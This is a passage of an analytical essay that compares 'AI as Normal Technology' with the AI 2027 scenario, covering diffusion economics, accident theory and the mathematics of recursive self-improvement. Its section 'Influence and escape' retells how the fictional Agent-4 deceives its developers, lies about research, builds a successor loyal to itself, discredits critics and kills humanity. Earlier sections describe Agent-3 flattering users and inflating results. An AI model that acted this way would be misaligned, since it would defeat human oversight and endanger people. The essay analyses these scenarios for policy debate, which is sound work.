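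Research on general-purpose technologies gives less support to the forecast in "AI as Normal Technology" that economic effects will be gradual. Once both the makers and the users of such a technology invest, each improvement encourages the next. David and Wright note that even simple economic models of these technologies produce slow and fast phases in turn. Productivity growth in American factories rose from 1% a year to 5% within a few years, which would not have seemed gradual to people in the 1920s. David and Wright also complain that economists have applied the term to so many things, from lasers to the factory system, that the idea may be getting out of hand. Calling AI a general-purpose technology is therefore little help in predicting how long its effects will take.

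Jeffrey Ding, who commented on a draft of the essay, applies similar ideas to international politics in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, rather than by dominating the newest industries, as many scholars think. Spreading the technology requires many people with ordinary engineering skills. In the late nineteenth century the United States overtook Britain economically, even though Germany led in advanced chemistry. Ding attributes the American rise to the spread of machine tools and mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in several electronics industries but was slower than the United States to use computers throughout its economy.

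Narayanan and Kapoor cite Ding to show that countries differ greatly in their capacity for diffusion. His cases support that and are a good reason to invest in technical education. But if the capacity differs, so does the delay before widespread adoption, and a well-prepared country could adopt AI much faster than the United States adopted electricity. Ding's argument also gives governments a motive to hurry. Narayanan and Kapoor say they see countries racing to develop models but not to adopt them carelessly. A government persuaded by Ding that adoption decides national power might start adopting AI carelessly, even though he recommends training engineers rather than cutting safety rules.

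### Engineers and sociologists on accidents

Narayanan and Kapoor take many of their methods of control from system safety, a branch of engineering, and cite a 2022 chapter by Dobbe that applies it to AI. Dobbe builds on the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Leveson treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even if no part breaks. For example, when the Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999, the likely cause was that its software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a landing and switched off the engines, although the sensors and software both worked as designed.

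Leveson and Clark Turner's study of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, is even closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. Its makers had removed the physical safety devices of an earlier model and relied on software instead. Leveson and Turner reported that the earlier model had a similar software fault, but its safety devices had kept it from hurting anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor want this kind of protection for AI because it works even when the software is wrong.

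Leveson's work also weakens the case for redundancy, one of the methods "AI as Normal Technology" lists. In 1986 she and John Knight had students separately write 27 versions of the same program and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than expected by chance. People who work separately still find the same problems hard. AI supervisors trained on similar data could likewise miss the same dangers, even if different companies built them.

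The sociologist Charles Perrow was much more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however well people run them. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one event quickly causes the next, leaving no time to intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it was closed. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, although they may be rare.

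The essay does not discuss Perrow, whose argument challenges it in two ways. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many layers of defence, but Perrow thought that adding safety devices can make a system more complex and so create new ways to fail. They also usually prefer to put control at the most local level possible. Perrow thought that complex systems need local operators who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central control, so no form of management suits a system that is both. He would expect local control to fail where thousands of fast AI agents depend on one another.

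Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other proposals answer Perrow better. If people can reverse an AI system's actions, or if it has to stop when something looks wrong, the system is less tightly coupled and people have time to think. Giving each program access only to what it needs also reduces the number of unexpected combinations. Since 1984, commercial aviation has become much safer while remaining complex, but nuclear power stations have had further disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is not a good test of Perrow's theory, which is about accidents that happen even when people use known methods. Narayanan and Kapoor say OpenAI had failed to use them.

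In discussing accidents that nobody prevents, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who in 2017 compared four ways to govern a new technology. Governments can analyse its risks or take precautions before anyone uses it, or rely on legal liability or resilience afterwards. Marchant and Stevens thought the first two suit AI poorly because its risks are hard to identify in advance. The argument is weakest for harms too large to recover from.

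### People with tools

The idea that machines should be compared only with people who also have machines resembles a tradition that began with the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), he described timing himself at work and finding that he spent about 85% of his thinking time preparing to think, for example by looking things up and plotting graphs. He proposed that computers do this routine work while people set goals, ask questions and judge the results. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly picture people specifying and overseeing what AI does.

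But Licklider thought this arrangement would be temporary, and he accepted that machines alone would probably do the best thinking in the distant future. He estimated that the partnership would last perhaps 15 years, then added that it might be 10 or 500. His argument doesn't imply that people with tools will always be the right comparison.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who later invented the computer mouse, argued that a person's ability to solve problems belongs to a system of language, tools, methods and training. To show this, he tied a pencil to a brick and had people write with it. They wrote slowly and badly, and he argued that if all pencils had been like this, our habits of thought would be different too. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same point when they say that biology does not limit human ability.

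Engelbart's experiment shows that tools change what a person can do, but not that the person will still contribute once the tool is better at the whole task, as chess engines are at chess.

### Earlier doubts about superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell to support their doubts about a single scale of intelligence. They do not cite two essays from 2017 that make several of the same points. One is "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions", in which Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had run MIT's AI laboratory, warned against judging a machine's general competence from its performance on one task. If a person describes a photograph well, we can safely assume that they understand it, but we can't assume this about a program. Judging a model's skill as a lawyer from an exam raises the same problem.

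Brooks also thought people greatly underestimated how long new technology takes to spread. The United States began launching GPS satellites in 1978 so that its forces could deliver bombs accurately, but they did not successfully use GPS for this until the 1991 Gulf War. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he expected advanced AI to arrive in a world already adapted to slightly less advanced AI.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, published "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" a few weeks after the parody about supersized machines. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of acorns. He also criticised "thinkism", the belief that more intelligence is all we need to solve problems. Nobody can cure a disease by thinking alone, because the experiments take time. "AI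 as Normal Technology" makes the same argument when it says that society will limit experiments on people.

Kelly's point about experiments has held up better than his point about dimensions, because a system better than people at nearly everything would be a superintelligence however many dimensions intelligence has. He also doubted that AI was improving exponentially. Narayanan and Kapoor don't make this claim. They don't need it, and their case is stronger without it.

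In their 2025 *Science* article, *Large A.I. Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, Farrell and colleagues reject the picture of AI as an agent more directly than Brooks or Kelly did. They call the discussion of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived" and compare the models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. Cosma Shalizi, one of the co-authors, explains the word "cultural" on his website (2025). An idea has to take some outside form, such as speech or a diagram, to pass from one mind to another. A cultural technology changes how this happens, as printing and sound recording did.

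Narayanan and Kapoor thank Henry Farrell for taking part in the workshop where they discussed their essay, but the two groups developed their arguments separately. Both expect slow change, for somewhat different reasons. Farrell writes in Programmable Mutter that new technology spreads slowly because it sets off enormous political struggles over who will benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on learning and reorganising. American electrification required political struggle as well as learning and reorganising, since utilities grew large and cheap partly by escaping town regulation. Farrell's account better explains why a useful technology can stall even when everyone knows how to use it.

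### From snake oil to normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's own research led them to the essay. "Against Predictive Optimization" (2023), which they wrote with Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas, examines software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting what will happen to them. The four reviewed 387 documents, studied eight systems closely, and argued that such software fails by its developers' own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. For example, a court may want to know whether someone will commit another crime, but its records show only whether the police arrested them again. Even with an accurate prediction, an official may not know what would help.

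The essay's claim about irreducible error also draws on work on prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2020 study led by the sociologist Matthew Salganik, in which 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as children's school grades and families' evictions. The teams had thousands of pieces of information about each family, yet their best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple model that used four. This is strong evidence that some life outcomes are hard to predict from survey data, but much weaker evidence about elections and wars, where forecasters can look for new information every day.

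The essay also uses these prediction systems to show that safety concerns slow adoption, since most of them still run on simple statistics from decades ago. But Salganik's result suggests that hospitals and courts may have kept the old models because the newer methods were hardly any better. If so, their slow adoption is poor evidence about how fast a much better technology would spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor also took ideas from their newsletter. In 2024 they wrote that AI companies were turning from "creating gods" to building products, which anticipates the essay's distinction between methods and applications. The same year they argued that safety is not a property of a model, because harm depends on how people use the model.

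Narayanan and Kapoor dropped much of the scepticism of their book *AI Snake Oil*. In the guide they tell readers not to mistake them for AI sceptics, and in the essay they assume that AI will become far more capable and ask what would follow. This makes the thesis harder to refute by pointing to a better model, but their success in exposing bad products also lends it little support. They could be right about sepsis alerts and crime prediction and still be wrong about how quickly institutions will change when the software works.

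## The AI 2027 scenario and the premises on which the two views part

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, is the most detailed story of how Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads its rivals by a few months and builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. The scenario draws on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and his colleagues offer it as their best guess, not a recommendation. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

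### Machines that write the code

In the scenario, a model called Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's work on algorithms by 50% in early 2026, so a week of research achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this ratio, here 1.5, the progress multiplier, and it covers everything research involves, including waiting for experiments to finish. Agent-2 raises the multiplier to 3 in January 2027, and Chinese spies steal the model in February. In March, Agent-3 becomes a "superhuman coder", able to do any programming task as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which match 50,000 of the best programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but the multiplier rises only to 4 because research involves more than coding.

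The date comes partly from METR's measurements. The length of task that AI could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years. Kokotajlo and colleagues then allow extra time for the gap between METR's tasks and real work.

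Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that a machine's success on test tasks shows how close it is to doing a job. They repeated this in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 statement in Asterisk that they wrote with Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and the researcher Nicholas Carlini. They accept there that AI may outscore experts on all the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but they expect people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The other side agrees that there is a gap between benchmarks and useful work but thinks it is smaller.

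The disagreement at this step is fairly mild, since even in the scenario, superhuman programmers have to wait for other parts of the work. The scenario's fourfold research speedup may still be too high. By Amdahl's law, instant coding could make research four times as fast only if coding had taken up at least three quarters of the time. The coding studies described earlier found that gains shrink between writing code and releasing software. On the other hand, faster coding might let researchers run useful tests they would once have skipped.

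### Machines that choose the experiments

Researchers also need judgment about which experiments are worth running. Agent-3 is slow to acquire this "research taste" because results take a long time and there is little data to learn from. OpenBrain responds by giving thousands of copies some chips and a research problem, and rewarding impressive results. By June 2027 the multiplier on algorithmic progress is 10. Overall AI progress speeds up only about fivefold, because half of it normally comes from adding computing power, which still grows at the usual rate. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

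Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can learn to replace researchers so quickly. In their AI as Normal Technology guide, they write that there are many more unsolved problems on the way to self-improving AI than they had realised, and that AI researchers may be unusually bad at finding new approaches. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they expect automation of AI development to increase gradually, because developers already rely heavily on AI.

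The AI Futures Project replies that its model has no sudden jumps either. It adds that the face of Mount Everest is also gradual, but you wouldn't want to ski down it. The two sides therefore disagree about how fast the change will be.

This step has a weakness that comes partly from the scenario's own details. Agent-3 flatters its users and makes weak experimental results look better than they are, because its training rewards whatever looks good. Such a system would be a poor judge of which research directions were promising. This would do less damage in AI research than in most sciences, though, because researchers can often find out within weeks whether a new training method produces a better model.

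### Whether self-improvement sustains itself

If AI could do all the research, whether progress sped up or slowed down would depend largely on how quickly good ideas became harder to find. Bostrom called this difficulty recalcitrance, and one number can describe it.

Here, "software" means how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power, and r is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of total research more than doubles software.

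Each time software doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling requires the total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it needs that many times as much new research as the last one did. The time it takes, compared with the last doubling, is therefore

2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the one before and takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, it needs four times as much research and takes twice as long. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

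| Doubling of software | Months if r = 2 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| Total | about 31 | 48 | 180 |

With r at 2, the formula would fit infinitely many doublings into about 41 months, which is impossible, so some limit would have to slow the growth. With r at 0.5, software would keep improving, but each doubling would take too long for the growth to count as an explosion.

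The calculation assumes that twice as many AI researchers do research twice as fast, but they might have to wait for chips to run their experiments. If doubling their number made research only 1.41 times as fast, then even with r at 2 every doubling would take 12 months. The scenario includes this bottleneck, which is why 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, raise the multiplier only to about 50. Better algorithms would ease the bottleneck by reducing the computing power that many experiments need.

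Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that the loop would eventually run into limits. They imagine that the cost of training a model like GPT-4 halves every year with human researchers, and every 3.65 days with a multiplier of 100. The gains would run out after perhaps 5 to 10 more halvings, by which point, within weeks, the model would be 32 to 1,024 times cheaper to train. Their argument needs r to stay above 1 only until a gain of that size is made.

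Fast progress today doesn't show that r is above 1, because research effort has also grown fast. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that the number of AI papers doubles in less than two years. If effort tripled while software doubled, r would be about 0.63 (log 2 / log 3), and a loop would fade. The AI Futures Project distrusts counts of papers and prefers estimates by the research group Epoch AI of what software research yields. That is the right quantity to measure, but any estimate of r depends on how researchers count past effort, and a modest error could move it across 1.

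The loop also requires AI to do nearly all of the work. A reader of the joint statement asked what would happen if AI automated 60% to 70% of research tasks and people still had to supply the new ideas. Under Amdahl's law, even if AI completed 70% of the work instantly, research would speed up by only about 3.3 times.

Evidence from 2026 about how much of the work AI can do is mixed. METR's estimates of how long a task AI can manage fit the scenario's trend, but people still often had to step in during OpenAI's longer agent tasks. The software company that told its engineers to double their output got about a 1.5-fold gain from AI. That happens to equal the scenario's multiplier for early 2026, but the number of code changes is much easier to raise than the pace of research. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of self-improving AI by 2028 at 60%. Clark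 has inside knowledge of his company, but he also has a stake in people believing his forecast.

### Limits outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer, that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, doesn't depend on r.

This argument is more convincing about deploying AI than about building it. A company whose software became a thousand times better would still not own any hospitals, and a law against using its product would still apply. But better software lets developers get more from the same chips, so chip supply limits development less than it seems to. The stronger limit is data about the real world, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention in the joint statement as a possible bottleneck.

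Even so, they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. That would not disprove all of it, since hospitals, for example, would still need time to change. Their advice not to worry much about the speed of development would be the hardest part to defend, because a single company could gain an enormous lead before most institutions had reacted to its previous model.

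### From AI research to everything else

In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI is vastly better than the best human AI researcher by November 2027, and much better than the best person at every cognitive task by December. A chart on the AI 2027 website shows a progress multiplier of 2,000 by then.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that skill at AI research would carry over to everything else. People learn much of what they know about medicine, law or running an organisation by dealing with the world, and an AI would have to do the same. The joint statement uses "strong AGI" for systems that can learn, adapt and work together at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor think that whether a system meets this definition depends on its environment as well as its design, so no company could build strong AGI in a laboratory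 just by making language models larger.

In the scenario, copies of Agent-3 solve this problem by finding ways for AI to learn from less data. Agent-4 still needs about 4,000 times as much computation as a human brain, though this is a great improvement. If AI could learn a new job from as few examples as a good apprentice needs, a shortage of real-world data would hold it back much less. Researchers can look for early signs of this by training a model only on simulated tasks, giving it an unfamiliar job in a real company, and measuring how much practice it needs.

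### Influence and escape

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Agent-4 deceives its developers because of how it was trained, not out of malice. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and rewards honesty only where someone can check, so it comes to treat honesty as a constraint to satisfy no more than necessary. Copies of Agent-4 try to build a successor that will serve their aims rather than OpenBrain's. OpenBrain's staff then discover that Agent-4 has been lying about research that could have exposed it.

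With China only months behind, the company and senior officials have to decide whether to go back to a weaker model. In one ending, they continue with the stronger one. The government uses the new systems throughout the military and among policymakers, partly because they do well on tests. The AI uses the race with China to argue for a larger role, discredits its critics and helps build robots. Once there are enough robots, it releases a biological weapon that kills everyone.

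Narayanan and Kapoor expect an AI system to prove reliable before it gets important work. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's systems meet that condition because they hide their aims well. To prevent the scenario's outcome at this point, people would have to limit what an AI controls, however well it performs. Both groups support such limits in their joint statement, where they agree that current AI should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions.

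Governments might not keep to that rule during an arms race, and Narayanan and Kapoor's decision to leave out military AI weakens their argument most here. The scenario also shows how a company could avoid scrutiny. OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it counts only outside release as deployment, so British officials see nothing while hundreds of thousands of copies work inside the company.

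### Scenarios, precedents and measurements

The two groups also disagree about what counts as a good reason to expect any of this. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that vague claims about the future are useless and that a precise story lets people check later who was right. But their precision can mislead, because they say the changes they place in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. A process that takes one year in the story could therefore take about ten weeks or five years.

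By November 2025, their median forecasts for strong AGI had also moved two to four years later since publication, to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. Forecasters should revise their forecasts in response to evidence, but a shift of that size in seven months is a reason not to plan around any particular year.

Kokotajlo has a better record than most forecasters. In 2021 he predicted AI that reasons step by step in writing, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on chip exports. His forecasts of social effects were poor, though the export controls, a political decision, are a partial exception.

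Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the history of earlier technologies and on measurements of the present. They are turning HAL, their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early-warning system for when AI agents cross a threshold for large effects in a particular field. In the essay they object to multiplying the harm of an outcome by its estimated probability, a common method in AI safety. They say the probabilities are personal judgments that often differ by factors of ten or more. People also disagree about how large the harm is, because some count every future life that extinction would prevent.

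The objection shows that a calculation can't settle the matter, but it doesn't remove the need to judge how likely a disaster is. A government that decides to wait has also judged the risk, even if it never writes down a number. Assuming that AI will follow the pattern of electricity is another judgment, because it depends on choosing electricity as the comparison.

Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for very advanced AI. Scott Alexander and his AI Futures Project colleagues guess that the essay means 50 to 100 years, because it compares AI with industrialisation and electricity. Alexander and his colleagues argue that even such a distant danger would deserve some preparation now, since people today wish that earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations and prescribed fewer antibiotics.

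### How each side's policy could feed the other's fear

The policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands goes furthest in the scenario's happier ending. The United States merges its leading AI projects, brings in outside researchers and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. The merged project builds a superintelligence that obeys a committee of company leaders and officials, who happen to use it well.

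This ending is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor fear most, which is people using AI to exploit or dominate others. The AI 2027 website also warns that whoever fully controls a superintelligence could seize total power. Narayanan and Kapoor object to developers running large organisations of AI agents in parallel with ordinary ones, as OpenBrain does, because this gives AI more autonomy and resources. They also see concentration as fragile, and cite the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many computers ran the same software. In the scenario, concentration means that China needs to steal from only one company.

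"AI as Normal Technology" favors competition and open models, which could equally make the scenario more likely. If r were above 1, more developers could start a self-improvement loop, and nobody can recall an open model after its release. Competition also reduces the leader's advantage, and in the scenario OpenBrain uses its narrow lead over China as an excuse to continue after the warning signs.

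Alexander and his colleagues think Narayanan and Kapoor exaggerate the conflict. They don't want to ban open models while leaving companies alone, and they expect company models to become dangerous long before open ones do. They think limits on the largest companies, or a treaty between the United States and China, would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control. They also question whether spreading AI widely helps governments respond to surprises. A government could cut off money to terrorists more easily if there were a few large banks than if there were thousands of cryptocurrencies.

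They are right about limits on the leading developers, which need not favour one fear over the other. But there is a real conflict over merging companies or restricting open models. The bank example covers only half of the problem, because although a few large banks are easier to supervise, they do more damage if one fails. Both groups support independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it.

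### Whether there is a middle position

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against a position halfway between the two views, but they also say a reader can accept their economic argument without their safety argument. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the second applies only to readers who already accept a few basic premises, notably that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible.

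The condition narrows the permission. People who expect slow change in ordinary businesses but think superintelligence is possible are the most likely to accept the economic argument and reject the safety argument.

A person can consistently expect AI to spread like an ordinary technology for now, give strong AGI a one-in-four chance within ten years, and worry about what happens inside AI companies, provided they distinguish the period before strong AGI from the period after it. In the joint statement, both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI. When AI takes over one task, people will move to others, and firms will hand over work gradually. Both groups also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade, because it would also be better than people at moving to new tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their view would then have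 failed or stopped being useful.

Expecting strong AGI by 2030 is inconsistent with expecting displaced workers to keep finding new tasks for decades afterwards. Averaging the two groups' dates would be no better, because neither group's reasoning supports the resulting forecast. Someone unsure which view is right should choose policies that work under both, and treat the remaining choices as bets that a government may have to reverse.

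### The premises side by side

| Premise | *AI 2027* | Normal-technology view | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long test tasks show how close AI is to doing a job | Largely yes, after an allowance for the gap | No, because tests leave out the hardest parts of work | Whether companies stop needing people in jobs where AI tops the tests |
| AI can learn research judgment inside a company | Yes, during 2027 in the story | Doubtful, and any progress will be gradual | Whether AI picks better experiments than experts do |
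| Self-improvement sustains itself | Yes, until it has produced very large gains | Unlikely, and outside limits would remain | Estimates of r, and of how far a shortage of chips slows research |
| Skill at AI research carries over to other fields | Yes, as AI learns from less data | No, because AI must learn from the world | How much practice AI needs in an unfamiliar job |
| A few early users can decide the outcome | Yes: AI companies, governments and armed forces | No, because effects depend on wide adoption | Whether internal use of AI gives one company a lasting lead |
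| Control works without alignment | Only while AI is near the human level | Yes, with limits on access and defences outside the model | Whether limits hold against models that testers train to evade them |
| People will keep power from systems they can't fully trust | Unlikely during a race | Likely, if law and liability make carelessness expensive | Whether companies and governments refuse access to systems that perform well |
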